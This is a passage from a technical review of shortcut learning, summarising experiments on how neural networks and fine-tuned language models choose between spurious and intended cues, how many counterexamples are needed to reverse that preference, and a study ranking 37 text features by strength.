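The networks still preferred the simple cue when it was less reliable than the others. In a version where the simple cue was right 95% of the time and the other cues, now with seven bands, were always right, six networks of different sizes scored 94% to 95% on new data. Shuffling the simple cue reduced them to chance, as before. Starvation alone doesn't explain this, because the simple cue carried almost no information on a tenth of the examples, and those examples should have kept a large gradient weight. The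 networks got 98% to almost 100% of the training examples right, which suggests that they memorized the difficult ones, as Puli's linear model did.

Paren cites 2026 work in which Transformers preferred simple Boolean functions so strongly that researchers could construct noisy datasets the models failed to learn.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared cues that people can name. In its training images of simple shapes, color, shape, scale and orientation always varied together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. On test images that separated these cues, all three architectures followed color, two of them almost exclusively. When color was excluded, they relied most on scale. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The rankings were largely the same across architectures and ten random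 initializations.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the rankings by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a cue. Far more settings of a network's parameters implement simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Their data fit this explanation, but they also fit starvation, which explains the rankings by how fast the network learns each cue. No training example contradicted any cue, so the experiment ranks the cues by availability but doesn't measure how many counterexamples it would take to reverse a preference.

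### Whether the network unlearns the shortcut

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied a shortcut's complexity and reliability and tracked what a network learned during training. The inputs were strings of bits, each +1 or −1. In one set of tasks, each cue was the product of its own group of bits, for example 4 bits for the shortcut and 10 for the intended cue. The intended cue always gave the correct label. The network had two layers with 100 hidden units and trained on new examples at every step, so it couldn't memorize any.

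The network learned the simple shortcut first and the intended cue later. Simpler shortcuts generally delayed learning of the intended cue for longer, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended cue slowed training noticeably. The shortcut's reliability made little difference up to about 80%. Above that, the time needed to learn the intended cue rose sharply, but even at 99% reliability the network eventually learned it perfectly.

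Their theory covers separate stages of training. At the start, the gradient towards the shortcut is proportional to the shortcut's reliability minus one half, and it shrinks by a factor of roughly √*n* for each bit added to the shortcut, where *n* is the length of the input. With a 100-bit input, making the shortcut one bit simpler therefore increases this initial gradient about tenfold, as much as raising the shortcut's reliability from 55% to 100%.

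Once the network has learned the shortcut, its best output based on that cue alone is the log-odds of the shortcut's reliability ρ, as in Alavi's linear model. The gradient towards the intended cue is then 4ρ(1 − ρ) times what it would be without a correlation:

| Reliability of the shortcut | Output based on the shortcut | Gradient left for the intended cue |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 96% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 64% |
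| 90% | 2.20 | 36% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4% |

The steep fall at high reliability fits the measured delays.

Learning the intended cue didn't necessarily erase the shortcut. A newly trained output layer could still detect a highly reliable shortcut in the network long afterwards, but a shortcut with about 60% reliability faded. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that adds up a separate contribution from each cue. As the margin from the intended cue grows, the best contribution from a 90% reliable shortcut falls from 2.20 towards 1.10. The paper gives the limit as zero, but its formula for the loss yields half the initial value. Because the intended cue can outweigh the shortcut, a network can pass every conflict test while the shortcut still affects its confidence.

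The two cues ended up in largely separate groups of neurons. Retraining only the output layer on balanced data reduced the weights on the shortcut's neurons almost to zero. In the product task, the average weight on the intended cue's neurons was 1.6 times the average weight on the shortcut's neurons before retraining and 57 times afterward.

This eventual correction depended on a steady supply of new examples. With a fixed set of 20,000, many runs never learned the intended cue well. The number of counterexamples needed also depends on the task. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, found that when the intended cue needed only a straight boundary, networks lost almost no accuracy even if the shortcut was independent of the label in only 1% of the training examples. When the boundary was more complicated, networks relied more on the shortcut as the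 share of such examples fell, especially if they were small.

Networks can also learn the two cues at the same time. This happened when Qiu and colleagues built cues from a series of steps, each of which makes the next easier to learn. Simultaneous learning matters for methods such as Just Train Twice, which treats a first model's early mistakes as likely counterexamples and gives them more weight when training a second model. On a hard version of this task, these methods identified the counterexamples poorly and didn't improve accuracy on them.

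### A proof for a linear shortcut and an XOR signal

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed a whole training run instead of separate stages in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input has *d* entries, all +1 or −1. The label is −*x*₁*x*₂, the XOR of the first two entries. The shortcut is *x*₃, which disagrees with the label in a fraction *q* of examples. The other entries are random. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss, using a new batch of examples at each step.

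The theorem assumes that *q* shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows. It also requires small initial weights, large batches, and a width and learning rate η within certain ranges. For a large enough constant *C*, it then holds with probability at least 1 − *d*^(−*C*) that after *T* steps the network's accuracy is

- at least 1 − *d*^(−*C*) on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label
- at most *d*^(−*C*) on inputs where it disagrees.

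*T* is of order log(*d*)/η if the initial weights shrink as a power of *d*, and smaller by a factor of log log *d* if they shrink only as a power of log *d*. The same kind of network can learn XOR in about log(*d*)/η steps when there is no shortcut, but with the shortcut its accuracy on conflicting inputs approaches zero in that time.

In the proof, the weights for both cues at first grow exponentially at similar rates, but the shortcut's weights get an early boost about √*d* times as large as the XOR weights do. Once the shortcut has produced large margins on most examples, those examples contribute very little to the gradient, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

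Only this last stage requires *q* to vanish. If *q* stays constant, the shortcut's weights should grow past the level that its reliability justifies and then shrink, which could let the XOR signal grow. In simulations with *d* = 100, the XOR signal overtook the shortcut when *q* was large enough, though some neurons continued to compute the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not fully prove this case, but they derive a formula for how long the XOR signal takes to catch up in a single idealized neuron. If its weight starts at 0.01, catching up takes 4.7 times as long when the share of counterexamples is 1% rather than 10%, and 32 times as long when it is 0.1%.

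The theorem therefore doesn't show that the model will rely on the shortcut permanently, and it doesn't give a safe percentage of counterexamples for a real dataset. Although 1/log *d* is 0.22 for *d* = 100 and 0.07 for *d* = 1,000,000, these values can't be used as cutoffs, because the condition concerns only how *q* behaves as *d* grows.

### When the reliability of a cue changes during training

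In these experiments, the shortcut's reliability stayed the same throughout training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), Park, Lee and colleagues changed it partway through. They added artificial textures to images and controlled how often the texture matched the object's class. They then trained networks further on data where texture predicted the class very well, and tested them on images whose texture belonged to a different class.

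On handwritten digits, a small convolutional network still relied more on texture after one pass over new data if texture had been more reliable in early training. It classified 63% of conflict images correctly if the texture had matched the digit 25% of the time early on, 13% if it had matched 75% of the time, and 3% if it had always matched. But the new data also favored texture, so the experiment doesn't show whether this reliance would have survived training on counterexamples.

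Lowering image quality didn't prevent reliance on texture when texture remained predictive. In one comparison, Park and colleagues trained two linear probes on a pre-trained image network. One used normal images in which texture matched the object 50% of the time, and the other used degraded images in which it always matched. Both probes scored about 89% when texture and object agreed. When they conflicted, the probe trained on normal images scored 72.5% and the one trained on degraded images scored 3.7%. None of the degraded images paired an object with a conflicting texture, and blurring can make an object harder to recognize while leaving its texture usable.

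A clean start gave little protection on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives averages over two networks trained from scratch, and shows how often they chose the texture's class on conflict images:

| Match rate in early training | Before further training | After 1 pass over shortcut-rich data | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 7% | 83% | 100% |
| 50% | 56% | 98% | 100% |
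| 75% | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The networks with a clean start weren't especially good at recognizing objects. Their accuracy on conflict images was only 30.5% before the further training. Networks that had learned the intended cue better would have had less error left to reduce by using the texture, so they might have changed more slowly.

### What dataset averages miss

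These results limit how well a cue's average reliability can predict a network's reliance on it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, networks that saw a 50% match throughout early training chose the texture 56% of the time. Those that started at 10% and then made one pass over shortcut-rich data chose it 83% of the time. If their first phase lasted at least two passes over an equally large dataset, the texture's average reliability was at most 40% for these networks, yet they relied on it more than the networks that saw a 50% match.

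Shuffling the data removes this problem, but the length of training still matters. With a 99% reliable shortcut, Qiu's network would have failed a conflict test early in training and passed one much later, even though the data's statistics never changed. The number of different counterexamples matters as well as their share. In a set of 1,000 examples, 1% is only ten counterexamples, which a large network can easily memorize. In a set of a million, 1% is 10,000, and learning the intended cue may be an easier way to fit them than memorizing them.

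Predicting which cue a model will rely on therefore requires knowing each cue's reliability in each phase of training, the length of each phase, the number of distinct counterexamples, and some measure of each cue's availability. For a fine-tuned model, the statistics of the fine-tuning data describe only the last phase. Qiu and colleagues found that image networks pre-trained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to a shortcut's simplicity and reliability than the same networks trained from scratch, apparently because they could already recognize the intended objects.

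## Adding counterexamples when fine-tuning pre-trained language models

Pre-training changes which cues a network can easily use, so Lovering and colleagues measured each cue's availability in the pre-trained model itself. They expected that the easier the intended cue is for the model to use, relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples fine-tuning needs before the model stops following the shortcut. Their study was the first to test this prediction directly.

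### Measuring ease of extraction in bits

Two cues can both be recoverable from a model with near-perfect accuracy but differ in how much training it takes to recover them. Lovering and colleagues call the ease of recovering a cue its *extractability* and measure it by *minimum description length* (MDL), which Voita and Titov had first used for probing. If a sender and a receiver have the same list of sentences, but only the sender knows which ones contain the cue, MDL is the fewest bits the sender needs to transmit this information as a string of yes-or-no labels.

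1. The sender transmits the labels of a small first block at one bit each.
2. Both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the classifier's predictions to compress the next block. A label costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave it. That is about 0.01 bits at 99%, 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and each new block is about as large as all the earlier ones together.

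The total is

MDL = *n*₁ − Σ log₂ *p*(label | sentence, earlier blocks)

where *n*₁ is the size of the first block and the sum covers all later labels. A cue is cheap to transmit if the classifier detects it reliably after a few examples. *Relative extractability* is the ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*), where *s* is the shortcut and *t* the intended cue. Above 1, the intended cue is the easier of the two.

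Lovering and colleagues trained the whole language model as the classifier, unlike the linear probes described earlier. Their MDL therefore measures how quickly the model can learn, through fine-tuning, to detect one cue when no other cue competes with it. In the language experiments, they measured the intended cue's MDL by training the model to distinguish "both" examples from shortcut-only ones, which a model also has to do to learn from counterexamples. A correlation between MDL and the number of counterexamples needed is therefore less surprising than it would be if MDL had been measured on a frozen model.

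### The design

Every training set started with equal numbers of "both" and "neither" examples. Lovering and colleagues then introduced shortcut-only examples at seven different rates. The table shows what the rates imply for a set of 2,000, the size they used for language:

| Share of counterexamples | Number | Reliability of the shortcut when present | Share of positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
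| 0% | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1% | 20 | 98% | 49.5% |
| 5% | 100 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 200 | 82% | 45% |
| 20% | 400 | 67% | 40% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 33% | 25% |

The 10% row has the same proportions as dataset A in the first section. In the 5% row, the shortcut is about as reliable as word overlap is in MNLI. At 50%, the shortcut becomes a cue for the negative answer, and a model that always answers "negative" is right three times out of four.

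The synthetic experiments used a small recurrent network (an LSTM) without pre-training. It classified sequences of ten numbers, with 200,000 sequences in each training set. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, and there were four intended cues:

| Intended cue | MDL(*t*), thousands of bits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 | 0.002 |
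| Two neighboring numbers are equal | 242 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 | 0.001 |

With the first cue, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples, but with the last cue, it failed even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut. It classified inputs well when they contained both the shortcut and the intended feature, but not when they contained only the intended feature.

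Sending 200,000 labels without a classifier would take 200,000 bits. The last two cues took more than that because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and made confident wrong predictions about the next ones. These tasks therefore compare a very easy intended cue with three extremely hard ones, and include none of intermediate difficulty.

### Twenty grammar datasets

The language experiments cover more of the range. Models judged whether a sentence is grammatical, and the intended cue was whether it obeys a particular rule. Seven datasets tested agreement between subject and verb ("the girls are playing"), and four tested words such as "ever" that need a suitable context ("no girl ever played", but not "a girl ever played"). The other nine tested sentences with a missing object ("I know what you recognized", but not "I know that you recognized"). The shortcuts included sentence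 length, tense, particular words, and whether a noun was singular. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, and for comparison trained an LSTM in which only the word vectors were pre-trained.

For each dataset, they recorded the lowest of the seven shares of counterexamples at which the model got almost everything right (an F-score above 0.99). Across datasets, the rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. When the intended cue was the easier one, models often learned it without seeing any counterexamples.

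Relative extractability usually predicted the required share of counterexamples better than the extractability of either cue alone. For RoBERTa, the shortcut's extractability alone predicted it about as well, with a correlation of −0.73.

A worked case shows what the ratio captures. Three of the datasets use the same agreement rule and the same kind of short sentence, and differ only in the shortcut. The appendix to the final version of the paper, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models* (2021), gives these values for BERT:

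| Shortcut in the grammatical sentences | MDL(*s*) | MDL(*t*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence begins with a word such as "often" | 12 bits | 150 bits | 0.08 |
| The noun before the verb is singular | 77 bits | 93 bits | 0.83 |
| The verb also agrees with the nearest noun | 305 bits | 113 bits | 2.7 |

BERT should therefore need the most counterexamples to stop relying on the opening word and the fewest to stop relying on the nearest noun. A person might have guessed the first, but would probably not have guessed that agreement with the nearest noun would be harder to learn than agreement with the subject.

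The ratio also depends on the model. For the opening-word dataset, it is 0.02 in GPT-2, 0.08 in BERT, 0.33 in RoBERTa and 0.55 in T5. The sentences are the same for all four models, so one can't calculate a cue's availability from the text alone.

### How firm the correlations are

The required share can take only seven values. The 20 datasets are variations on three grammatical rules, so they aren't independent tests. In two datasets, the models could not learn the shortcut properly even on its own (BERT needed more than 3,000 bits for each), so it is no surprise that they didn't rely on it.

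The final version excludes such cases from its main analysis. Its appendix gives somewhat weaker correlations with the required share, at −0.79 for BERT, −0.71 for RoBERTa and −0.55 for T5. GPT-2's correlation of −0.29 is not statistically significant.

The main analysis in that version uses a different measure, the average F-score over all seven shares. On the project's summary page, Lovering and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.57 for T5 and 0.73 for GPT-2, which are positive because a higher F-score is better. The result for GPT-2 depends heavily on the measure, while those for BERT and RoBERTa hardly change. The accuracy of the classifiers used for the MDL had no predictive power because the classifiers learned nearly every cue almost perfectly.

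Lovering and colleagues say that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. Something else about a pair of cues could affect both the MDL and the number of counterexamples needed. They suggest testing this by training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, that makes one cue easier to extract, and then repeating the fine-tuning.

In the language experiments, an F-score above 0.99 shows that the model stopped relying on the shortcut alone, but not that it learned the grammatical rule. A model trained on "both", "neither" and shortcut-only examples can get all of them right with the rule "positive only if both cues are present". This rule still uses the shortcut, and only inputs with the intended cue but not the shortcut would reveal that. Lovering and colleagues had such inputs for the number sequences but not for language, where they are often impossible to write. For example,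 the word "ever" is grammatical only near a word like "no", so no correct sentence has the intended cue without a trigger word that a model could memorize.

### More pre-training, fewer counterexamples

If availability depends on pre-training, more pre-training should change how many counterexamples a model needs. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with 13 versions of RoBERTa. They pre-trained 12 from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

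Each of the 20 tasks paired one of four linguistic cues with one of five surface cues. In one task, the label was positive if the main verb ended in "-ing", and in training the word "the" occurred in exactly those sentences. The conflict test used sentences from new templates. The score was the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels, which is +1 if the model always follows the linguistic cue and −1 if it always follows the surface cue.

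Counterexamples replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set. Unlike Lovering's, they included both sentences with only the linguistic cue and sentences with only the surface cue. The share of positive labels therefore stayed the same, and the rule "positive only if both cues are present" no longer fitted the data.

| Words of pre-training | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic cue began to win |
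|---|---|
| 1 million | the switch was never complete, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | partly with none at all |

Even RoBERTa-base often followed the surface cue when it had no counterexamples, but a few could be enough to change that. In the task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalized titles, it followed the verbs when ten of the 10,000 training sentences were counterexamples. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples.

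The models' reliance on surface cues also varied by cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples in the training data, but they strongly preferred capitalization to the linguistic cues. Only RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted the label perfectly. An average over the 20 tasks therefore poorly predicts a model's preference within any particular pair of cues.

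Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on each cue separately. Most models could detect most of the linguistic cues after little pre-training, long before they preferred them, although two of the four cues needed about 100 million words of pre-training data. The researchers conclude that during pre-training a model first learns to represent linguistic features and only much later learns which ones matter.

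Lovering's results suggest another explanation. Further pre-training might have kept making the linguistic cues easier to extract after accuracy reached its ceiling, and the preference might simply reflect this. The separate tests would not have shown this, because they measured whether a model could learn a cue, not how many examples it needed. Deciding between the two explanations would require measuring MDL in all 13 models.

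The comparison doesn't isolate the amount of text either, because RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web text, while the others were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books. No model was trained on an amount between 1 billion and 30 billion words. But the required share also fell among the models that Warstadt and colleagues trained themselves, so RoBERTa-base isn't the only evidence for the trend.

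*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You* reaches a less hopeful conclusion about pre-training in general. It finds that, as a rule of thumb, pre-training helps a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but doesn't correct for biases in the fine-tuning data. Both findings can be right if pre-training reduces reliance on a shortcut only where it makes the intended cue easier compared with the shortcut. Pre-training on text presumably does this more for verb forms than for capital letters.

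### The same test with reinforcement learning

The experiments above all used labeled examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering's test with rewards. They took a version of GPT-2 already adapted to film reviews and trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. Each prompt was a short prefix followed by the beginning of a review, and the model wrote a continuation. Another language model scored the sentiment of the text. If the prefix contained the intended cue, more positive text earned a higher reward. Otherwise, more negative text did.

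The researchers chose the prompts, so the frequency of each cue stayed fixed during training. The cues indicate which behavior will earn reward and aren't goals that the model pursues, so this setup is closer to supervised learning than a test of proxy goals would be.

| Intended cue | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" instead of "movie" | the prefix begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
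| a high rating out of 10 | the word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| an even number of spaces near the start | a dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The last column gives the share at which the model earned high reward on shortcut-only prompts. With the most extractable intended cues, the model did so at every share, including zero.

The order fits the prediction, but the individual steps are less certain. The first two ratios have margins of ±0.05, so the rating may not have been harder to extract than the word "film". The 50% result probably doesn't show that the model learned to count spaces, because its reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply at that share. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which already earned a good reward because three quarters of the training prompts called for negative text.

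In the rating task, more counterexamples also improved the reward on prompts that had only the intended cue, but they didn't reliably do so in most of the other tasks, which mostly had harder intended cues. The "film" task shows how this can happen. The training prefixes were "A film review:", "A movie review:" and "Movie review:", and only the first called for positive text. A model can get every training prompt right by writing positive text only after that exact prefix, and such a model wouldn't necessarily write positive text after "Film review:". Cruz and colleagues likewise suggest that the model may have learned the three training groups separately.

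The researchers discarded runs that failed to earn high reward on "neither" prompts, reasoning that developers wouldn't use such models. This is reasonable for studying successful training, but it means the results don't cover all the PPO runs. A larger GPT-2 and a second task, in which toxicity replaced sentiment, gave similar results. For the larger model, the researchers reused the smaller one's MDL values because of hardware limits.

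### SFT, DPO and KTO on Llama models

The models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and developers now fine-tune much larger ones to write whole answers. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) studied this setting in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, using three Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. They compared SFT and DPO with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single answers marked as good or bad instead of pairs. They trained each model with each method on nine training sets, each at two levels of "spuriousness" (10% and 90%), which produced 162 trained models.

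The training sets covered school arithmetic, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints. In some sets, the good answers contained an unnecessary element, such as a date or the word "number", which the bad answers lacked. In others, the good answers came from a narrow range. For example, all the correct results in the *restricted range* set lay between 1 and 5, and the good answer in the *omission* set was always "no answer". The 10% and 90% figures are the shares of the training data with such a pattern.

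Going from 10% to 90% mainly makes the shortcut more frequent, and it remains a sign of a good answer wherever the researchers inserted it. A counterexample in preference data would be a pair in which only the rejected answer has the date. The researchers didn't add any such pairs, so these percentages are not shares of counterexamples.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary test questions, averaged over the three models, at 10% and then at 90%:

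| Training set | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, extra words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Arithmetic, restricted range | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Documents, extra words | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Documents, dates | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Documents, answer late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Documents, omission | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
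| Instructions, tiny vocabulary | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

In the two remaining instruction sets, most models scored close to zero at both levels, so those sets provide little evidence about the effect of the shortcut.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task. DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic, and SFT did better in most of the document tasks. The scores support this conclusion, but from 10% to 90%, SFT lost 36 points on omission and 12 on answers late in the text, while DPO never lost more than 3 points on any set. SFT was still the most accurate method on three of the four document sets at 90% because it had started higher.

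A stable score doesn't show that a model ignored the shortcut. An arithmetic solution can be correct even if it includes the word "number" for no reason, and so can an answer with an unnecessary date. Shuieh and colleagues measured only accuracy, so a model could have learned to add the word or the date every time without scoring lower. The omission set is different because the shortcut is a wrong answer to most test questions. Even there, SFT did what its objective requires, since about nine in ten of the example answers were "no answer".

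The training settings also differed between the methods. SFT made three passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.00002. DPO made one pass with a learning rate of 0.000003, and KTO made one pass with 0.000005. DPO also penalizes departures from the starting model. The DPO models scored between 28% and 31% on every document set at both levels, as one would expect if training had changed them little. Their scores may therefore have been stable because the models were trained less, not because preference optimization makes models less prone to learning shortcuts. The results table doesn't include scores for the starting models, so it doesn't show how much each method changed them.

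Using a larger model didn't prevent the omission shortcut under SFT. The 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47% to 7%, a larger drop than in either smaller model. With KTO, it lost only 3 points, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 23.

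## Ranking 37 text features by which one wins

Lovering and colleagues needed two description lengths for every pair of cues to predict which one a model would follow. If each cue had a fixed strength, one ranked list would be enough to predict the result for every pair. In August 2026, researchers tested this idea on 37 properties of text, using an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They gave each cue a single number, its *feature strength*. The difference between two cues' numbers predicted fairly well which of them a small language model would learn.

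People designed these experiments, but AI systems ran most of them. The researchers checked the designs and confirmed by spot checks that the code reproduces the main numbers, but they did not review the code in detail. They are about 80% confident in the overall story and think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong. They worry most about the texts, which language models wrote and labeled.

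### Two cues that always agree

Suppose someone wants a classifier that separates code from prose, but all the code in the training set comes with Spanish text and all the prose is in English.

| Text | Category by language | Category by code | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | X | X | training |
| English prose | Y | Y | training |
| Spanish prose | X | Y | conflict test |
| English code | Y | X | conflict test |

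Both cues are perfectly reliable and equally frequent, so the statistics of the training set don't favor either. The model reads a passage and answers X or Y, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct letter. The letters have no inherent meaning, so the model has to learn from the examples what separates the categories. Here it learned to separate Spanish from English.

The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred one answer by that answer's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the answer's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A probability of 50% is 0 nats, and 99.995% is about 10. Each extra nat multiplies the odds by 2.72.

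The score for a contest between two cues was the log-odds of the answer that the first cue called for, averaged over the two conflict cells. For example, one classifier had learned from texts in which emotional tone always went with lying. It labeled an emotional but accurate text about the human skeleton "emotional" at 10.4 nats. It labeled a flat text full of falsehoods, including the claim that underground engines drive the tides, "not emotional" at 5.6 nats. For these two texts, tone beat lying by an average of 8 nats. Averaging also cancels any fixed preference for one letter, because it helps the cue in one cell and hurts it equally in the other.

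The 37 cues ranged from surface properties (many numbers, many negations) through style and structure (formality, story or explanation) to content (false claims, harmful advice, sycophantic replies). Nine were mechanical marks, such as a planted nonsense word, capital letters throughout, or leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits. Of the 666 possible pairs, the researchers could build 663. They trained on both versions of each pair, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

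Both categories in a contest drew on the same topics. The researchers matched the lengths of the test texts but not those of the training texts, so length could have been a third cue. But length predicted the winner barely better than chance (0.53, where chance is 0.50).

### One number for each cue

The model of feature strength is

margin of A over B ≈ *s*_A − *s*_B

where *s* is a cue's strength, and the researchers chose the strengths that fit all the measured margins best by least squares. If A beats B by 6 nats and B beats C by 4, A should beat C by 10. Only differences matter, so adding a constant to every strength changes nothing. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way: each player has one number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the expected result. A lead of 400 Elo points means expected odds of ten to one, which is 2.3 nats.

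To test the model, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted the omitted pair's margin. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in margins for fine-tuned models (an R² of 0.74) and 85% for linear probes. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes.

This is like predicting a match between two players who have already played dozens of others. It doesn't show that anyone could rate a new cue without first running contests with it. Strength alone only summarizes which cues win, and explaining why they win requires a measurement made before training.

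For each cue, the researchers calculated how far its presence shifts the model's average activations. When they measured this shift at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, it ranked the cues much as fine-tuning did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Unlike Lovering's measure of extractability, this one doesn't require training the language model, so the model's activations before fine-tuning already indicated most of the ranking.

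A single strength score per cue doesn't fully predict which cue wins, because the winner can depend on how the two cues are paired. When a confident tone went with happiness and a hedging tone with sadness, the model learned mood, but when the researchers reversed the pairing, it learned confidence. The winner also changed with the pairing when sycophancy competed with hedging and with remarks in parentheses. These changes usually involved cues with related activations, but the researchers found no rule that predicted them.

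Results were also unstable when two cues were closely matched. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which cue won, and in about 40% of fine-tuning runs on near-ties, the model gave the same letter for nearly every text. The researchers conclude that these models used neither cue. But a model that answers X only when both cues point to X uses both, and it would also give the same letter for every conflict text, so those texts alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

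The ranking also comes from contests between only two cues. When the researchers tested six cues together, the probing and fine-tuning results agreed only partly, in a way that depended on the layer they probed. Real fine-tuning data has far more than two cues, so this disagreement matters more for practical predictions than the near-ties do.

### Strong and weak cues

Leetspeak and language, which affect nearly every word of a passage, were among the strongest cues. But a cue can win after fine-tuning without covering much text. Many of the planted marks did far better than their effect on the average activations would suggest, possibly because attention lets the model pick out one unusual string, which probes that average over the whole passage can't do. The fine-tuning and probe rankings therefore agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation was 0.87 for the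 first 21 cues, before the researchers added more planted marks and safety-related cues.

Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest cues. To detect a lie, the model has to compare a claim with facts it has learned, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters may not have learned enough of them. With Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, all the safety-related cues became stronger under fine-tuning. The increase was large for harmfulness and smaller for the rest.

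Making the losing cue more blatant changed the winner only in close contests. The researchers rewrote texts to intensify that cue, for instance by making every sentence a lie. This shifted fine-tuned models towards the cue by 3.7 nats on average and reversed 58% of near-ties, but it did not reverse contests decided by 10 to 30 nats. Probes shifted by only 0.22 nats.

The rankings carried over well to other models. In a sample of 100 pairs, the probe ranking correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those of four models from three families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.92. This consistency is somewhat surprising, because Lovering and colleagues had found that the ratio for the same pair of cues varied more than twentyfold between models. The newer models had much more pre-training, which may have made them more alike.

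### Why the larger shift wins in a probe

For linear probes, a short calculation explains both which cue wins and why strengths subtract neatly. Let *m* be the average activation over all four kinds of text. Suppose that switching the first cue's value moves the activation by a vector *a*, switching the second's moves it by *b*, and the two effects are additive.

1. The training texts in category X have both cues at their first value, so they center on *m* + (*a* + *b*)/2. Those in category Y center on *m* − (*a* + *b*)/2.
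2. A simple probe scores a text by how far it lies from *m* in the direction from Y's center to X's, which is *a* + *b*.
3. A conflict text where only the first cue points to X centers on *m* + (*a* − *b*)/2.
4. Its score is (*a* + *b*) · (*a* − *b*)/2 = (|*a*|² − |*b*|²)/2, because the terms in *a* · *b* cancel.

The probe therefore follows the first cue if |*a*| is larger than |*b*|, and each cue's strength is proportional to the squared length of its shift. If *a* is 3 units long and *b* is 2, the score is (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5. Reversing the pairing replaces *b* with −*b*, which has the same length, so the same cue wins. This fits the finding that reversals occurred almost only with fine-tuning.

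Alavi's linear model leads to the same square when no example contradicts either cue, because a cue's size is a factor in both its weight and the input. Hermann and colleagues' kernel argument also compares squared sizes.

The calculation is exact for a probe that assigns each text to the nearest class center, and approximate for the strongly regularized probes that the researchers trained. It doesn't cover fine-tuning, which changes the activations.

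### Counterexamples and a third combination

The researchers also took texts from the two conflict cells, labeled them according to the weaker cue, and added them to the training set as counterexamples. For both fine-tuning and probes, they found that the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training set.

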